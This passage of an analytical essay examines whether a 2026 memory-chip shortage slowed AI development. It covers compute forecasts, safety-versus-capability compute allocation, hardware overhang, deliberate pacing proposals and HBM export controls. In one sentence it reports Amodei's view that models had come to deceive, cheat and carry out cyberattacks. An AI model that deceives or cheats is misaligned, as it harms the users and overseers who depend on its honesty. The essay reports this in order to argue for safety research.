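Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reaches a similar conclusion by looking instead at lead times, the time between planning a project and releasing its results. A laboratory can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see results before they commit more money, so the delays accumulate. On the old trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

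The memory shortage is a good example of this problem. It is less clear that longer lead times had slowed investment by 2026, given how fast OpenAI's spending was growing. Epoch AI's more optimistic *AI 2030* argues that compute, investment and hardware can probably all keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has developed a model of how AI might automate its own development. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an analysis based on that model, estimates that if a company suddenly lost 90% of its R&D compute, progress would become about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

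At first progress slows tenfold, because training slows by that much. But the company still has its best model and its researchers keep finding better algorithms, so each remaining chip gradually achieves more. Progress recovers until it matches the pace of software improvement. The argument comes down to this formula:

slowdown = (k × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here k is how many times slower the missing chips make research, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If k is 4 and β is 1, for example, the slowdown is 6.3-fold. If ideas didn't get harder to find, the slowdown would equal k. The answer depends heavily on the current pace of software progress, which is very uncertain, and on how much experiments matter, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers.

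Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company was using 64% of its compute for such research, so the limit would cut the compute used for that research by more than three quarters. A memory shortage that deprives a leading laboratory of a tenth of its chips is a much smaller cut.

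Other models suggest that moderate changes in compute matter less than other unknowns. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. That initial rate is close to Epoch AI's figure for chip sales, so its 2032 date for near-complete automation of AI research doesn't depend on unusually fast chip growth. The date was most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better models lead to more automation. The relative importance of labour and compute made little difference, because both were growing fast. But Thomas Kwa, who built the model, used only one path for compute growth, so his results don't show what a severe shortage would do.

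### What happened in 2026

If the shortage had slowed AI dramatically, some of the usual measures should have shown it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of small interactive environments. People could solve all of them, while the most advanced AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. The 30-point gap shows how much the software around a model can contribute without a new training run.

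METR's time horizons also grew faster than before. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, down from the project's previous estimate of 5.5. The faster trend began in 2024, so it isn't specific to the shortage, but there was no sign of a return to the earlier doubling time of seven months. This fits poorly with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which a shorter doubling time requires faster growth in R&D compute. OpenAI's total spending on compute did rise sharply in 2026, but some of the speed-up probably came from reasoning models and AI help with research, which the model doesn't account for separately.

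In late 2026 OpenAI published a graph of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of its training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration over the past year or so". Pretraining loss is perhaps the most relevant of the three measures, because pretraining takes a lot of compute and a better set-up at test time can't lower the loss.

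The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed in the same way as Hassabis's. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August.

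The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. That is a narrower goal than Hassabis's AGI, so the two dates aren't directly comparable.

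Hassabis and the AI Futures Project were watching the same models improve, so their forecasts weren't independent. Both have reasons to emphasise short timelines. Hassabis helps lead a company that sells AI, and the forecasters want governments and companies to slow its development. But those motives existed before 2026, so they don't easily explain why both moved their dates earlier during the year.

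### How much time could it have cost?

The 2026 results rule out the standstill that India Today's report suggested, but the shortage may still have caused a delay. Even if AI advanced faster than anyone expected, it might have advanced faster still with more memory chips, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

No existing measurement could detect a small delay. In the model of the 90% cut, the speed of progress varies roughly with compute to the power of 0.78. If that also holds for small cuts, a laboratory with 10% fewer chips needs about 8% longer to make the same progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far too imprecise to distinguish a twofold speedup from, for example, a 2.2-fold speedup with unlimited memory.

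The companies behind these results, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were also the most likely to get chips. Smaller developers and university researchers had far less bargaining power. If the shortage kept them from testing ideas in 2026, the leading models' scores would hardly show it.

Some of the shortage's effect may also come later. A model released in November 2026 relied on research and accelerators from earlier that year or before, so experiments that laboratories postponed in 2026 could hold back the models of 2027.

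By the same rule of thumb, a laboratory that spends two years with 10% fewer chips ends up about two months behind where it would have been, and one with half the chips ends up about ten months behind. No laboratory has published how many accelerators it lost to the memory shortage, but half seems far too high for the leading companies. Google's supply of TPUs was still growing quickly in 2026, and by the end of the year a lack of logic chips would have kept the industry from using much more memory anyway. The most plausible estimate is a delay of a few months at most, which is less than Hassabis's own forecast moved between May and October.

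## Would a slower supply of chips make AI safer?

In January 2026, a month before he told CNBC that memory was a choke point, Hassabis said of AI's pace, "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast." He was speaking to Albergotti of Semafor ahead of the World Economic Forum in Davos, and had just named memory chips as the current limit on AI, though he expected the limit to be "something else tomorrow". He said there was a lot to think through before AGI, from commercial questions to philosophical ones, and not much time to do it.

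The interview also discussed how progress slows when companies withhold research they would once have published, which Hassabis called understandable but "a shame". It is therefore unclear how far his "good thing" remark referred to the memory shortage. The phrase "natural guardrails", used to suggest what shortages could provide, is Albergotti's.

Hassabis described the same shortage to CNBC purely as a problem, because it kept models from users and chips from researchers. But the head of a laboratory can want the whole industry to go more slowly and still want more chips for his own laboratory. If every laboratory lost a tenth of its accelerators, they would all have more time and none would fall behind the others. A laboratory that gave up a tenth on its own would fall behind, so a worldwide shortage can slow development when no single company has much reason to slow down by itself.

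### What the extra time could be worth

The basic argument for a slower pace is that safety research takes time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that this holds even if AI systems do most of the research.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to support a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which made them worth studying. Amodei believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers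 intend) could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He also wanted more time for public debate about how the technology should be used.

Delay would also do harm if safe and very capable AI would cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. By his rough calculation, even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that reduction is easy to achieve for the first few years of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose analysis Carlsmith discusses, considers only people alive today and concludes that at most a few years of delay would benefit them.

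On the same figures, a three-month delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. That is a modest reduction to expect if laboratories use the time well, but the main dispute is over whether they would.

### Safety research needs chips too

The economist Li Gan models the problem in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). A laboratory divides its compute between capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and customers. In the reference case, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

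Gan distinguishes step risk, which comes from training a more powerful model however long that takes, from state risk, the further risk that comes with each month a model of a given power is in use. Slower capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of power, but it also prolongs exposure to state risk at that level.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at a rate that depends on safety's share of compute, not the total amount. In his main example, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute. If a shortage cut the compute for every use by 10%, capability research would slow by about 5% and safety research wouldn't slow at all, so the shortage would help safety.

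But that result depends on the assumption about shares. If safety research slows by 5% as well, each new level of capability arrives about 5% later, and safety researchers have done the same amount of work by then as they would have without the shortage. The only effect is more months of state risk. The important factor is how fast safety research goes compared with capability research, and a shortage doesn't necessarily change that.

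The best reply is that safety research uses few chips, so it is easy to protect. If a laboratory uses five of its 100 accelerators for safety and loses 10, it can keep all five by cutting everything else by 10.5% instead of 10%. A lot of the work Amodei has in mind also uses existing models, so it may not need the largest training runs. But a shortage gives a company no particular reason to protect safety research. At Google, researchers with less favoured projects had to wait.

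A related worry is that companies will use scarce chips to serve paying customers instead of for research. That would hurt safety research, but it would probably hurt capability research more, since there is far more of it to cut. It also doesn't seem to have happened everywhere. Gan cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If companies did move chips from capability research to customers, they would be doing part of what some advocates of a slowdown want.

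### Could progress jump when the chips arrive?

A slowdown could also backfire if it ended suddenly. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, laboratories can immediately train far larger models than before. Capabilities then rise quickly towards where they would have been without the ban, leaving safety researchers and the public no time to adapt. This stored-up potential is called a hardware overhang. If the available compute grew 2.5-fold a year during the ban, laboratories would have about 98 times as much at the end as at the start.

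The research group then looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, including 135 entries in a database of costs and production, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once people put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite get back to the old trend.

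One likely reason such jumps are rare applies strongly to AI. The argument assumes that the chips keep improving while AI stands still, but AI companies are the main reason anyone makes these chips. A ban would remove many of the customers. (Racing cars, by contrast, were never an important market for jet engines.)

The overhang argument fits a memory shortage even less well, because the missing chips don't exist and nobody is stockpiling accelerators for laboratories to use later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* is more sympathetic to the argument, but says it "clearly doesn't apply" to policies that raise the cost of compute, and a shortage raises that cost too.

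Some catching up is still possible. Suppose a laboratory has 10% fewer accelerators than it wanted, then receives all the missing ones in a single quarter. If its compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, it would rise by 40% that quarter instead of the usual 26%. The extra increase equals about six weeks of ordinary growth. For a laboratory that had only half the accelerators it wanted, the extra would equal nine months of growth. Researchers would also have improved their algorithms during the delay, so each late accelerator would achieve more than it could have earlier.

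The bigger danger is a glut, because if memory prices collapse, laboratories could expand faster than they would have without a shortage. AI Impacts mentions a sudden fall in the cost of compute as one way training could scale up quickly, but leaves it out of the analysis. It also argues that extra time is most useful just before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have better models to study and politicians are paying attention. A shortage that slowed AI in 2026 and a glut that sped it up in 2029 could therefore do more harm than good, even if the net delay were zero.

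### A shortage compared with a deliberate slowdown

In July 2026, while leading AI companies were struggling to get memory, over 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

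*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, which includes speeding up when institutions can cope. Nobody can deliberately adjust a memory shortage in that way. If researchers discovered an alarming flaw in a new model, memory makers would keep delivering as many chips as before, and they couldn't deliver more once it was fixed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing more generally. Amodei published the plan on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

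Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. It had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

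The AI Futures Project's modelling in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued, so its researchers could keep finding improvements and use them once training began.

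Waiting periods do better in the same model. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the automation of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

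Having 10% fewer chips for two years would delay a laboratory by roughly two months. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but the memory shortage may well have slowed some laboratories more than Anthropic's six-week delay did, though nobody intended it.

The months gained are not equally useful, though. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capability research shows the difference. The table applies a 10% shortage, spread evenly, to Larsen and Dean's example company and compares it with their own illustration of a reallocation. (Their percentages don't quite add up to 100.)

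| Use of 100 accelerators | Before | With a 10% shortage | With reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 58 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 17 | 51 |
| Filters against misuse | 4 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Safety and other research | 4 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The reallocation gives safety research nearly three times as many accelerators and customers far more too, while the shortage leaves everyone with fewer. Gan's results also suggest that how a laboratory divides its chips can matter more than how many it has, though the numbers depend heavily on the model. If AI development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe (an assumed figure), moving compute from customers to safety research early on would cut that to 51% without slowing capability research. If the chance were 25%, the same move would cut it to 14%.

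One advantage of a shortage is that it needs no enforcement, because companies cannot use HBM that was never made. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, companies would have to log every job on every accelerator, classify it as capability research or something else, and let an independent auditor check the result. Some jobs would be hard to classify, and a company could try to hide others. A shortage also affects laboratories that would never sign an agreement, though it tends to be hardest on the small ones.

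Commentators disagree about how much slowing would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Even on his optimistic assumption that there will be six more generations of Claude before AI becomes critically dangerous, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days. If Lifland or Häggström is right, a memory shortage that delays AI by a few months is almost irrelevant to safety. It matters more if Amodei is right, but even he was hoping for a year or two.

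### Memory as a point of control

Governments can also make chips scarce on purpose. HBM is convenient to restrict because few companies make it and it has little use outside AI, so a government can limit its supply without directly affecting people who buy phones.

The United States restricted China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Earlier export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best finished accelerators, but they could still design their own and import the memory. The Commerce Department's new rule covered HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every generation then in production. It also applied to foreign companies that used American technology, so Samsung and SK Hynix had to comply, as did Micron.

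Chinese chip designers had stocked up on HBM, so the rule did not cut them off immediately. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis judged that HBM would become the main limit on production of Huawei's Ascend accelerators as those stocks ran down. That month Huawei announced that its next Ascend chips would use HBM it had developed itself. Somebody still has to make that HBM in large numbers, however, and the US also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

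Export controls were still part of the American debate in late 2026. Amodei wanted the US to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) put America's advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and argued that this, more than a research lead of a few months, would let the US slow down safely. The ratio can't show how much the HBM rule achieved, because it also reflects the controls on finished chips and American companies' enormous spending.

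Better algorithms gradually reduce an advantage in compute. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a ninth of the compute and equally good algorithms would take about 25 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. The estimate's 95% range, 5 to 14 months per halving, gives 16 to 44 months. Lifland and colleagues point out that progress in China might also slow if American laboratories slowed, since the models Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable.

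Memory makers would ordinarily lose sales by turning away Chinese customers under the HBM export controls. Because of the shortage, they had sold out in 2026 anyway, and any stack that didn't go to China went to another buyer, most likely an American company. The controls therefore mostly determine who gets accelerators, and don't reduce the number in the world by much. They may even speed up the leading laboratories, unless those laboratories use their lead to go more slowly.

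A government that wanted to slow its own laboratories could limit their HBM as well. The US would need South Korea's help to control production, and Carlsmith's greatest concern about international restraint is that it could concentrate too much power in a few hands. The same HBM works equally well for chatbots, experiments to make models more powerful and experiments to make them safer, so a government that wanted to restrict only some of these uses would still have to regulate what companies do with their chips.
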